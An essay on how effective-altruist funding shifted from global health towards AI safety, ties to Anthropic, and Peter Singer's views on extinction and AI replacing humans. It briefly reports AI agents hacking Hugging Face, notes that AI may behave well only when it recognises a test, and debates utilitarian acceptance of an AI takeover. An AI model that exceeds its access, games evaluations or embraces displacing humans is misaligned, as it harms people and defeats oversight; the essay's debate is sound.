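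In November 2026 Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health had for many years received "much more money than AI" (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). He was right about the years up to 2025, but in 2026 funding for the two is probably roughly level. The funders in the AI safety bulletin expect to give AI safety about $1.8 billion this year, or about $1.5 billion without the OpenAI Foundation, which has no particular link to effective altruism. GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion, and Coefficient and others will add several hundred million dollars for health outside GiveWell.

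### From the first AI grants to the FTX collapse

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015. It made its first very large grant in the field in 2017, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. The grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it announced the grant.

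Most of the early grants were far smaller. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project to run a summer programme for future AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Longterm Wiki cites an outside analysis that puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, or 12% of everything it gave. By that count, Coefficient committed more in August 2026 than in those eight years combined, though the analysis may define AI safety more narrowly than Coefficient does.

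For most of 2022, it looked as though a second funder might match Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had tried "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate, as Matt Wage did on Wall Street. According to Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, MacAskill persuaded him to try it after the two had lunch in 2012. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser. They hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, mostly to protect the long-term future from AI, pandemics and other dangers.

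By mid-2022 the Future Fund had committed about $130 million in more than 250 grants and investments. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

If the Future Fund had lasted, funding for catastrophic risks might have overtaken funding for global health within a year or two. Instead, funding for almost every cause fell. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a November 2025 compilation of the main funders' grants, calculated that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term causes and 23% for animal welfare. The compilation adjusts for inflation, so these falls are somewhat larger than they would be in cash terms.

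### Did AI money come out of aid?

Suppose a donor gives $100 million to health and $20 million to AI one year, then $70 million to health and $50 million to AI the next. The donor has clearly moved $30 million from health to AI. A loss to health is much harder to detect when both budgets grow, because the health budget might have grown faster if the donor had never taken an interest in AI.

Open Philanthropy came closest to the first pattern in 2023. It had put $350 million into GiveWell's recommendations for 2022. In October 2023 it promised $300 million over three years, which cut its support to $100 million a year. GiveWell had aimed to influence $1 billion of donations in 2025, but it lowered its forecast to between $400 million and $800 million, partly because it expected less from Open Philanthropy. GiveWell did not expect that support to continue after 2025.

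Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) looks back at that decision. Coefficient has a "bar" for its work on health and well-being, which is the least good per dollar that a grant must be expected to do. If there is less money to spend on health, or if there are better ways to spend it, the bar rises and Coefficient turns down programmes it would once have funded. In 2023 it raised the bar for three reasons:

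- Its donors' assets had fallen.
- The division of money between its portfolios had shifted.
- It had found more cost-effective opportunities.

Only the shift between portfolios could have moved money from health to AI, and Coefficient does not say how large it was or which portfolio gained. The fall in assets would have meant less for GiveWell even if Open Philanthropy had no interest in AI risk. The better opportunities included other ways of helping the poor, such as developing new medicines and persuading governments to improve their aid, so some of the money GiveWell lost went to other work on global health.

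Coefficient has since decided that its comparison was unfair to GiveWell. The two organisations estimate benefits differently, so Coefficient multiplies GiveWell's estimates by a "fudge factor" before comparing them with its own. In 2022 it set the factor at 1.18. In 2025, researchers from both organisations checked a new sample of grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. GiveWell was more sceptical about whether policy work would succeed and how long the effects of such grants would last. Coefficient gave both organisations' views equal weight and raised the factor to 1.6. It also found that health made up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants rather than 50%, and it values health more highly than income. Together, these changes make GiveWell's programmes look 44% better.

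That correction is large compared with the differences that determine where the money goes. Two groups of experts with similar aims disagreed by a factor of three when comparing programmes that can mostly be observed. Comparisons between malaria nets and AI safety are far less certain, so Coefficient's division of money between them must depend heavily on judgement.

The revised figures in the grant compilation of November 2025 show total funding rising and GiveWell holding steady, though not keeping pace with the rest. The compiler had originally seen a "squeeze" on global health that year to pay for AI and other long-term causes, but the 2025 data were incomplete. The compiler had estimated GiveWell's yearly total by doubling its grants from the first half, and Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After readers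 supplied better data, the compiler withdrew some of the original observations.

Both budgets have grown since 2024. Moore and Hoeijmakers put global health at about 40% of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024, and Moore puts it at about 35% in 2025. Total giving rose from $650 million to about $1 billion, so the amount for global health still grew, from about $260 million to about $350 million. The shares for catastrophic risks, 20% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, aren't directly comparable because the 2024 figure leaves out another 20% for meta charities. Coefficient's commitments to AI and biosecurity are probably a better measure of the change. They roughly doubled in 2025, from $198 million to $416 million.

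In December 2025 Coefficient set aside $175 million for GiveWell in 2026, and in July 2026 it raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion. GiveWell has been able to lower its bar for funding from eight times its benchmark to six, which it thinks will allow about $90 million of grants this year that it might not otherwise have made. If money that health programmes used to receive were going to AI, GiveWell would have had to raise its bar and reject more programmes, as Coefficient did in 2023.

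Even when both budgets grow, AI grants can use money that would otherwise have helped the poor. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, acknowledges that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes. If health charities could spend $1 billion at GiveWell's usual cost per life saved, it would save about 200,000 lives. They could not spend that much more immediately, because Coefficient already expects practical limits to stop GiveWell from spending all of its new funding in 2026. But those limits should matter less as GiveWell hires more researchers and finds more programmes, so a large AI budget will take more away from health work in later years. Anyone who accepts Singer's principle therefore has to ask whether the AI grants do as much good as saving those lives would.

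Donors other than Coefficient have mostly given their new money to health. Moore's estimates and the earlier ones imply that these donors gave global health about $300 million in 2024 and $690 million in 2025, while their giving to catastrophic risks stayed at around $100 million. The 2025 figure for catastrophic risks is probably too low, because Moore had no data for that year from some funders of AI safety. One of them, Macroscopic Ventures, gives roughly $30 million a year. But even adding $40 million would leave most of the growth in health.

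Cuts in government aid also pushed funders towards health. The United States froze much of its foreign aid in January 2025, and GiveWell responded with emergency grants. One grant of $3 million supported clinics in Somalia that had closed or cut their hours, and GiveWell expects it to prevent more than 550 deaths. In the first half of 2026, GiveWell made about $50 million in grants that directly addressed gaps the cuts had left in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention. Berger cited the cuts as one reason Coefficient sees more good opportunities to give. The cuts probably pushed some private donors towards health too, although Moore is unsure how much of GiveWell's growth they explain.

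### How people moved

Opinions shifted towards catastrophic risks before most of the money did. About 2,500 people involved in effective altruism answered the 2019 EA Survey. Global poverty was still the most popular single cause, partly because the list divided catastrophic risks into AI, pandemics, nuclear war and others. When respondents had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than chose global poverty. In 2024, such risks received only about a fifth of the money.

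In the same survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future. So roughly a quarter of all respondents had once put global poverty first and no longer did.

These percentages may not describe everyone who gives in this way. People choose whether to take the survey, and many hear about it through the movement's own websites and newsletters, so it probably reaches committed members better than donors who only give to GiveWell. More than 30,000 people gave to GiveWell in 2024, about 12 times as many as answered the 2019 survey.

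The careers service 80,000 Hours has gone further than the movement's donors. In 2025 it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of advanced AI go well. It kept its older advice on other problems online, but planned to do most of its new work on AI. A student who asks it how to do the most good is now much more likely to hear about AI safety than about malaria. Robinson says that AI safety gets "the most emphasis" of any cause in effective altruism, but that it would be false to equate the two.

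Berger's views have changed similarly. He joined Coefficient's predecessor to research global health and spent most of his time there on health and American policy. At first he doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow, but it did not. By March 2026 he thought rapid progress was the most likely course, though he noted that investment bubbles also form when people extrapolate from recent trends.

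Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that he had found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was "totally wrong". His account shows how some members changed their minds, but not how common that is, because people who were put off and left are unlikely to attend a conference.

Some people have moved from philanthropy to AI companies. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated questions such as how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Berger says that some people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company,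 and that they consider this work about as useful as making grants.

But global health has not run short of staff. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. The AI safety bulletin lists about 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient, so the two largest teams are about the same size. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient for the OpenAI Foundation, where he still works on health, leading efforts to use AI to prevent and treat disease.

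GiveWell's researchers and Coefficient's AI team work at different speeds. In 2025 GiveWell's researchers spent tens of thousands of hours on investigations and approved 131 grants. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, which Gowers advises, 12 days after their first conversation. A typical AI grant at Coefficient now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Speed makes sense if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, but it leaves little time to find out whether a grant is likely to work.

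### The Anthropic fortunes

Even the 2026 budgets may soon look small, because many of Anthropic's founders and employees own shares that they will be able to sell once the company goes public. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that all of its founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Amodei had already taken the Giving What We Can pledge as a student.

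By early November 2026 Anthropic had filed the prospectus for its share sale, and OpenAI was also planning to sell shares. TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* reported that almost 100 pages of Anthropic's prospectus covered risks. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the two sales could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to around $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. It would also be about 20 times the $2 billion that the whole effective giving network moved in 2025.

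Nobody knows how much of this will reach the movement's causes. The estimate includes OpenAI, and many of the new donors will have other interests. Share prices can also fall, and people can take decades to keep a pledge. Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it would eventually handle, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

There are a few hints about their choices. According to Moore, some of the people who stand to become rich have given to GiveWell for years, while others are working with organisations such as Coefficient on animal welfare, biosecurity or AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years on Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly to global health. But people who have spent their careers at an AI company may feel especially responsible for AI, and they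 know that field better than malaria.

If even a tenth of Berger's $40 billion a year went to global health, that would be four times what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. Health charities would then struggle to spend the money well, and AI safety would no longer seriously compete with them for it. GiveWell says it is hiring and looking for larger programmes partly to prepare for new donors. Coefficient gives the same reason for expanding AI safety groups now, since organisations need time to hire before they can use much larger budgets.

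### Ties to the AI industry

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. His criticism about letting AI take over applies to what Singer wrote in 2015 about intelligent machines replacing humans. A good deal of evidence supports the criticism about entanglement, which is mainly about money and friendships.

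Several of the largest funders of AI safety were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also invested. So did Eric Schmidt, whose foundation funds AI safety research, and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures. Bankman-Fried led the second round in 2022. They may well have invested to help a safety-minded company succeed, but they also stood to profit from its growth.

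Personal ties add to the problem. Karnofsky, who spent years deciding which AI safety groups to fund, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The movement also trains safety staff for the industry, and MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of them at some of the biggest companies. People who hope to work at Anthropic, or have friends there, may find it hard to say that the company should stop building more powerful systems.

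Torres, a former member of the existential risk community and now one of its harshest critics, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its share sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres considers this dangerous because prominent effective altruists praised Bankman-Fried, a donor who turned out to be a fraudster. In Torres's view, they were too willing to excuse how he made his money because of what it could buy. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's founders have committed fraud. But in 2022 many organisations made plans that depended on a single company's success, and a fall in AI share prices could leave AI safety groups short of money too, possibly just as the industry cuts its own spending on safety.

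Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is becoming the "Anthropic Foundation". He doesn't think it has the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and he says many of its staff come from outside effective altruism. Most of the roughly $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. Coefficient's other donors gave a total of a little over $200 million in 2025. So the movement's main funder has depended more on one couple than on AI companies, though Anthropic's share sale could change that.

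Other effective altruists reject the idea that the movement is a single bloc. It has no leader, which Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, considers a good thing. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, told AFP that effective altruism is based on values rather than identity, and that people interpret those values differently. Dario Amodei now distances himself from the movement. But a movement without a leader can still depend on its donors, because many separate charities can all avoid offending the same few people.

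A better reply is that the funders pay for work that could restrain the industry. Tallinn wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches, although he led Anthropic's first investment round. Coefficient has supported Redwood Research since Redwood's early days, and Redwood helped investigate OpenAI after a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complains that organisations with ties to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. If he is right about their lobbying, these organisations are trying to limit AI companies much more than Williams's title suggests.

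A better test would be how these groups act when Anthropic itself is at fault. Redwood investigated a rival company, and supporting regulation of the whole industry may not hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. Suppose that in 2028 a safety group gets most of its budget from Anthropic shareholders, and its researchers conclude that the company should halt its next model. Publishing that finding might reduce the value of the shares, and therefore the group's budget. Coefficient could reduce this risk by committing money several years in advance, or by funding such work with money from donors who own no AI shares.

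## Does Singer think preventing extinction outweighs helping people now?

Singer has not claimed that preventing extinction comes before helping people now, but he does not reject the idea on principle. His main reason for favouring people alive today is that we can be more confident of helping them. In August 2024 he wrote that 1% of world output would hardly be too much to spend on preventing extinction. Less than three months later he told an interviewer that he did not know how the loss of our species compares with a tragedy that strikes people now. When he won the $1 million Berggruen Prize in 2021, he gave the money to organisations that help people in extreme poverty or reduce the suffering of animals on factory farms, according to *Should We Care About Existential Risk?* (Vogelman and Sherman, 2025), a podcast episode in which he was a guest.

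### The theory he gave up

In the 1970s Singer proposed an alternative to the total view in a chapter for *Ethics and Population*, a collection edited by the philosopher Michael Bayles. Derek Parfit criticised his proposal in the same book. In a podcast interview, *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), Singer said he had been defending "something like a person-affecting view". He called Parfit's criticism "devastating" and said he had more or less dropped the idea because he had no adequate reply.

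Parfit's best-known objection to person-affecting views relies on the fact that large policies change who is born. Suppose a government uses up its country's natural resources within a generation. As a result, people take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. Two centuries later, none of the people alive would have existed under a more careful policy. Their lives are poorer than those other people would have had, but still worth living, so the policy has made none of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that there was nothing wrong with what the government did to the future, which hardly anyone believes.

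Since then, Singer has been unsure what to put in its place. He is sympathetic to the total view because it is coherent and he has found nothing better. But it leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, 2,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit of well-being each, are a better population than 10 billion people with excellent lives at 100 units each, because their total well-being is twice as large. In 2019 Singer was inclined to say that "maybe we just have to swallow" this, because he distrusts our intuitions about such strange choices. Five years later, he said he was still open-minded about it.

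Singer has changed his mind more clearly about what makes a life go well. He used to think it was satisfying people's preferences, and he now thinks it is pleasure and other good states of consciousness. He did not connect this change to his sympathy for the total view, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that his position on population had not really changed much recently. The two might seem connected because someone who never exists has no preferences to frustrate, but the world still contains less pleasure without them.

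### A small credence in a huge future

In the same interview, Singer accepted that the argument for longtermism does not require certainty about the total view. Extinction in 2019 would have killed 7.7 billion people, and he thought it might also have meant the loss of a vast number of good future lives. He was unsure whether that loss counted, but he thought he could not ignore it for that reason alone. He reasoned that if our species might last a billion years, giving those lives even some weight makes the expected value of survival very great.

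If 10 billion people live in each century for a billion years, there will be 100 million billion lives. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the total view is right might count a hundredth of those lives, which is still more than 100,000 times the number of people alive in 2019. Even a one-in-a-million chance leaves 100 billion lives. The conclusion that preventing extinction outweighs helping people now therefore hardly depends on how plausible the total view is, and that should make us as suspicious as Pascal's mugging does.

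The conclusion also depends on humanity surviving for a billion years. In Thorstad's simplest model, a constant 20% risk of extinction each century makes the whole future worth only four centuries of human life, or about 40 billion lives. Someone who gave these lives a tenth of their normal weight would count them as four billion, about half the number of people alive in 2019. Future generations would then be a good additional reason to prevent extinction, but they would not settle whether preventing it matters more than aid.

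Singer has doubts about always following expected value. In May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical gamble in *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023). The gamble had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth, just as happy as ours, and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Cowen had once asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing this game, double or nothing, and Bankman-Fried had said yes.

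Each round raises the expected number of people by 2%, so after ten rounds it is about 22% higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840. Singer said this seemed to be a case where "you don't want to maximize expected utility". He added that in reality nobody can keep doubling the world's happiness, and admitted that he had not solved the paradox.

Someone who takes Cowen's gamble and a longtermist both base their decision on a small probability multiplied by an enormous total, even though the gambler risks extinction and the longtermist wants to prevent it. Singer declines to reason this way about Cowen's gamble, so he needs some reason to do so when deciding where to donate.

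### Does "an open question" fit the 2013 essay?

In November 2024, David Marchese of the New York Times asked Singer about longtermism in the interview *Peter Singer* (Marchese, 2024). Singer said it would be a tragic loss if our species became extinct, but he called it "still an open question" whether it is as bad for a happy life never to begin as for an existing person to be deprived of one. When Marchese asked him to compare extinction with tragedies that might happen now to a billion people, he said, "I can't give a good answer to that."

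Some of this is compatible with what he wrote with Beckstead and Wage. They did not say whether preventing extinction should take priority over global poverty. Someone can believe, as they argued, that existence benefits people and still wonder whether missing out on it is as bad as losing it. But they also found it plausible that if the Toba eruption had wiped out humanity, the suffering and death would have been trivial next to the loss of everyone who has lived since. That is hard to reconcile with being unable to say whether extinction is worse than a disaster for a billion people.

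Much of the essay's confidence may have come from Beckstead, since the essay follows his thesis closely. But Singer used a similar argument without him in 2014, in his book with de Lazari-Radek, and accepted it again in 2019. It seems more likely that Singer has become less sure. He may also not have had space in a newspaper interview to explain how he would weigh a theory he only partly believes.

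Singer does not think distance in time makes future people matter less. He told Marchese that if he could be certain of reducing more suffering in 1,000 years than he could today, doing so would be the right thing to do. He also distrusts the common-sense feeling that present people come first. He thinks we have it because our ancestors survived by dealing with immediate dangers and could do nothing about the distant future.

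Singer also can't easily defend aid by saying that the poorest people have a special claim. He believes, though it makes him uncomfortable, that we should make 95% of a population significantly better off rather than use the same resources to make a few very badly off people slightly better off. So his case for helping people now has to rest on how much good the help does and how sure we can be of it.

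Marchese suggested that someone who sees a fire in the yard should put it out rather than keep working on a fire retardant that might one day save millions of people. Singer agreed, because you can be highly confident that putting out the fire will do good, and you can return to the retardant tomorrow. That works for a single fire, but millions of children die of preventable causes every year, so a donor who waits until they are all safe will never fund work on preventing extinction. The pond case is so demanding for the same reason when we apply it to aid.

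### Does anyone know what would reduce the risk?

If Singer prefers helping people now because he is more confident that it works, his preference should change with the evidence. His view of some risks has already shifted. In Matthews's 2015 interview, he thought it would not be easy to find the best strategy against bioterrorism. By 2019, he thought we had a good idea how to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and said the same might be true of pandemics.

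Asteroids remained Singer's clearest example. NASA was already tracking the large ones, and he wanted someone to develop the technology to deflect them. In September 2022 NASA tested this by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour, a change that anyone with a good telescope could check.

Singer put AI in a different category, and in 2019 he still thought it was "hard to be confident" that anything we did would help. Robert Wiblin replied that a leading machine learning researcher could surely do something better than guess, such as working on more reliable algorithms. Singer agreed that some people could. But he had talked to researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things humans can) might be 50 years away. If so, he said, we would understand the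 problem much better in 20 or 30 years.

This is a reasonable argument for waiting if the 50-year figure is right. Researchers who don't know what a dangerous system will look like may waste their effort on the wrong design, while the same money could save children's lives now. Wiblin pointed out that experts' forecasts ranged from about ten to 100 years, and he wanted some people to start early as a kind of insurance. Singer didn't object, and said he was in no position to tell the researchers who expected AI sooner that they were wrong, but he considered the work "a relatively modest kind of investment".

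By 2023 Singer thought there was too much emphasis on the dangers of advanced AI, though he said he was not an expert. He suspected that people in the field were drawn to aligning a superintelligent system with human values because it is a more interesting problem than reducing the suffering of farmed animals. That may well be true of some of them, but it does not explain people like Karnofsky and Berger, who started out working on global poverty and resisted the case for AI for years. Nor do people's motives show how large the danger is, since an interesting problem can also be urgent.

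### What has changed since 2019

Seven years after Singer mentioned the 50-year forecast, it looks much too slow. Some safety researchers now expect to face the danger soon. One of them, Paul Christiano, sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Anyone who agrees with him cannot safely wait 20 or 30 years to learn more.

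Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but is more worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another. Like all such estimates, Hubinger's is a personal judgement. If it is right, the expected death toll from AI averages at least 80 million a year over that decade, around 20 times the number of young children who now die each year in poorer countries.

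People outside AI companies share the concern. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Singer's doubt, though, was mainly about the remedy rather than the size of the danger. It is more relevant to his doubt that 72% of respondents wanted more priority for AI safety research, since presumably few of them thought it was useless.

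Singer's contrast between asteroids and AI still holds, though. NASA could test its method on a harmless asteroid and measure the result. Researchers can test safety methods on today's AI systems, but they cannot be sure the same methods will work on a more capable one. An AI system might also behave well only because it recognised the test, a problem that does not arise with asteroids.

The remedy also need not be technical. Gowers mentions a treaty to slow AI development, which would resemble nuclear arms control, and Singer thinks we know roughly what helps reduce the risk of nuclear war. But no donor can be confident of getting governments to agree to such a treaty.

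### One per cent of world output

Singer's strongest statement in favour of preventing extinction came from a conference on existential threats in Montenegro in May 2024. Some attendees felt that governments were neglecting the subject, and as the conference ended Singer joined a small group to draft a public appeal. It called on rich countries in particular to invest "significant resources" in finding the best ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Singer then wrote about the appeal in a Project Syndicate column, which appeared in the Oman Observer as *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024).

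The appeal did not say how much money would be significant, so Singer cited Toby Ord's proposal to spend 1% of world output each year. That would be 1,000 times what Ord believed the world was spending in 2020, but Singer wrote that "it would be hard to argue that it is too much".

World output was about $110 trillion in 2024, so 1% was about $1.1 trillion. Singer based his case on Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over the next century. He described this as the chance that our species will become extinct, although Ord's figure also covers other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent collapse. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the whole risk is one of extinction and that world output and population stay the same. Over a century the world would spend $110 trillion. The cost of each life saved, counting only as many people as are alive today, would then depend on how much of the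 risk this removed:

| Share of the one-in-six risk removed | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.4 billion | $80,000 |
| One tenth | 140 million | $800,000 |
| One hundredth | 14 million | $8 million |

Even the last figure is below the $10 million or so that American regulators will pay to prevent a death, though poorer countries would set a lower limit. By that standard Singer is right if the risk is anywhere near as high as Ord thinks, even without counting future generations. The money would do less good than donations to GiveWell's charities, which save a life for about $5,000, even if it removed the whole risk. But those charities could absorb only a tiny part of $1.1 trillion a year.

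The column therefore does not imply that preventing extinction outweighs aid. Singer was writing about how much of the world's output governments should spend on preventing extinction, and spending 1% leaves plenty for malaria nets. In 1972 he had compared Britain's gift to the Bengali refugees with the cost of Concorde. Similarly, governments could pay for both aid and extinction prevention by spending less on things that matter less than either.

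In the column, Singer mentioned the vast number of people who would never exist if we died out, but he attributed the concern about them to "many philosophers" and did not say that he shares it. He used climate change to explain why those philosophers care about the difference between a disaster and an existential one. In some scenarios, most of the earth becomes too hot to live in, but people survive in Antarctica and the far north, and their descendants repopulate the planet when it cools. Singer wrote that if nothing worse can happen, climate change is not an existential risk. However, the conference appeal he had helped to draft lists it among the risks to humanity's survival.

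Singer, Rakić and colleagues (2025) make the same claim about 1% in *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*, their introduction to a journal's special issue on the conference. They repeat much of Singer's column almost word for word and cite it for the claim. They date the conference to May 2025, which must be a mistake, because the column about it had appeared the previous August. The introduction adds no new argument, but it suggests that Singer's uncertainty in the interview with Marchese had not led him to withdraw the claim.

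### Happiness rather than the species

Singer thinks human extinction would be bad because of the happiness it would prevent, and that the species has no value of its own. Cowen tested this by asking whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if the universe had many other intelligent beings, too far away ever to reach us. Singer said it would be "just the same loss". He saw nothing special about a universe with no sentient life at all, except that nobody would be left to repopulate it. Beckstead had used a similar example in his thesis.

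Earlier in the same conversation, Cowen had imagined aliens who come to Earth, may do away with us, and would be happier here than we are. He said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on their side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. At first he said the aliens would have to be wiser than us, give full weight to human interests and still conclude that a better world required us to go. Cowen objected that this made them too nice, and that they might simply be happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still took their side, because their victory would then produce more happiness overall. He said he had no particular loyalty to his own species.

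This matches what he wrote in 2015 about intelligent machines that might replace us, and it sets him apart from most people who worry about extinction. For him, a takeover by machines that feel nothing would be the worst outcome, since all future happiness would be lost along with us. But if conscious, happy machines took our place, he would have to ask how happy they were and how many there would be. In 2023 he agreed with Cowen that the language models of the time were not sentient. In June 2025 he was a guest on The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* (2025), part of a podcast series about which intelligences would deserve to steer the future after humans.

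### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks beliefs like these are dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that if AI systems become sentient, they might feel far more pleasure than we do from the same energy, and there could be far more of them. Anyone who wants to maximise total well-being would then have to favour giving them nearly everything. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks thinks this shows that utilitarians would choose the AIs over humans if they could not have both.

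Hendrycks quotes Singer as saying that a sentient AI would deserve moral status at least like that of animals. This is weak evidence on its own, because we can give animals moral status without giving them control of the planet. Singer's answer about the aliens supports Hendrycks much better.

Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies wants humanity to die out, but he fears what they might do if human survival conflicted with a larger total of well-being. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge of society, researchers who believed that AI systems would make better decisions might be tempted to release systems that could take control, accepting some risk of human extinction for the sake of the machines' future happiness. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction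 because they expect AI to be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, and Hendrycks does not identify anyone who has acted on such a belief.

Several effective altruists answered him in an online discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that a utilitarian has good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems may be incapable of well-being or may mostly suffer. Another argued that a system with the wrong goals would not try to make anyone happy, so even someone who hoped for blissful machines would first have to work out how to make AI safe. A third doubted this, because a machine that cared only about its own well-being might achieve it very efficiently after killing us.

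These replies show that Singer should oppose almost any AI takeover that is likely to happen soon, but not that he should oppose all of them. Hendrycks could still fairly say that our survival should not depend on a calculation about happiness.

Singer can also defend himself with a point he made to Cowen, that we should follow rules of thumb when we cannot trust our own calculations. He blamed Bankman-Fried for being too confident and allegedly ignoring a rule as basic as not stealing from his clients. A researcher who secretly released a powerful AI for the good of the universe would be making the same mistake on a much larger scale. But Singer and de Lazari-Radek have also argued that it can be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, which weakens this defence. Someone sure enough of the calculation could use that argument to justify what Hendrycks fears.

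Hendrycks proposes a theory called Eigenism, on which we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. That would let us put humans ahead of machines, as parents put their own children ahead of strangers. But one participant in the discussion noted that, by the theory's own figures, a family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures put together. Eigenism would also undermine Singer's drowning-child argument. It implies that a child with malaria in Nigeria has a much weaker claim on a donor in London than a child next door, which Singer set out to deny in 1972.

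Someone can reject the aliens' takeover and still accept a duty to help distant strangers. Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that if his own theory were wrong, the only plausible alternative would be to do as much good as possible without breaking certain absolute rules. A rule against killing people to make room for happier beings would forbid the takeover without weakening the duty to help a child who needs malaria medicine. Singer himself does not accept absolute rules. He said he would torture an innocent child if that were the only way to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb.

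## Is Singer right that extinction risk should not dominate effective altruism?

Singer accepts that preventing extinction is important, but for years he has told effective altruists not to put so much emphasis on it. He argues that extinction risk attracts too few people to the movement, that people who think nothing matters as much as our survival might excuse terrible acts, and that helping people escape poverty may protect the future about as well as anything else.

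### The movement's public face

When Wiblin and colleagues asked Singer in 2019 about effective altruism's biggest mistakes, he named its narrow focus. Some effective altruists wanted to concentrate on a few rich and sophisticated donors. Singer thought the movement could change philanthropy as a whole, and most donations come from people who are not billionaires. He wanted global poverty, and perhaps animal suffering, to draw those people in. He was "troubled" that existential risk was close to becoming the movement's public face, because he thought far fewer people would respond to it.

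Singer said it was reasonable to spend a "very significant proportion" of the effective altruism movement's resources on risks from asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, though he refused to name a percentage.

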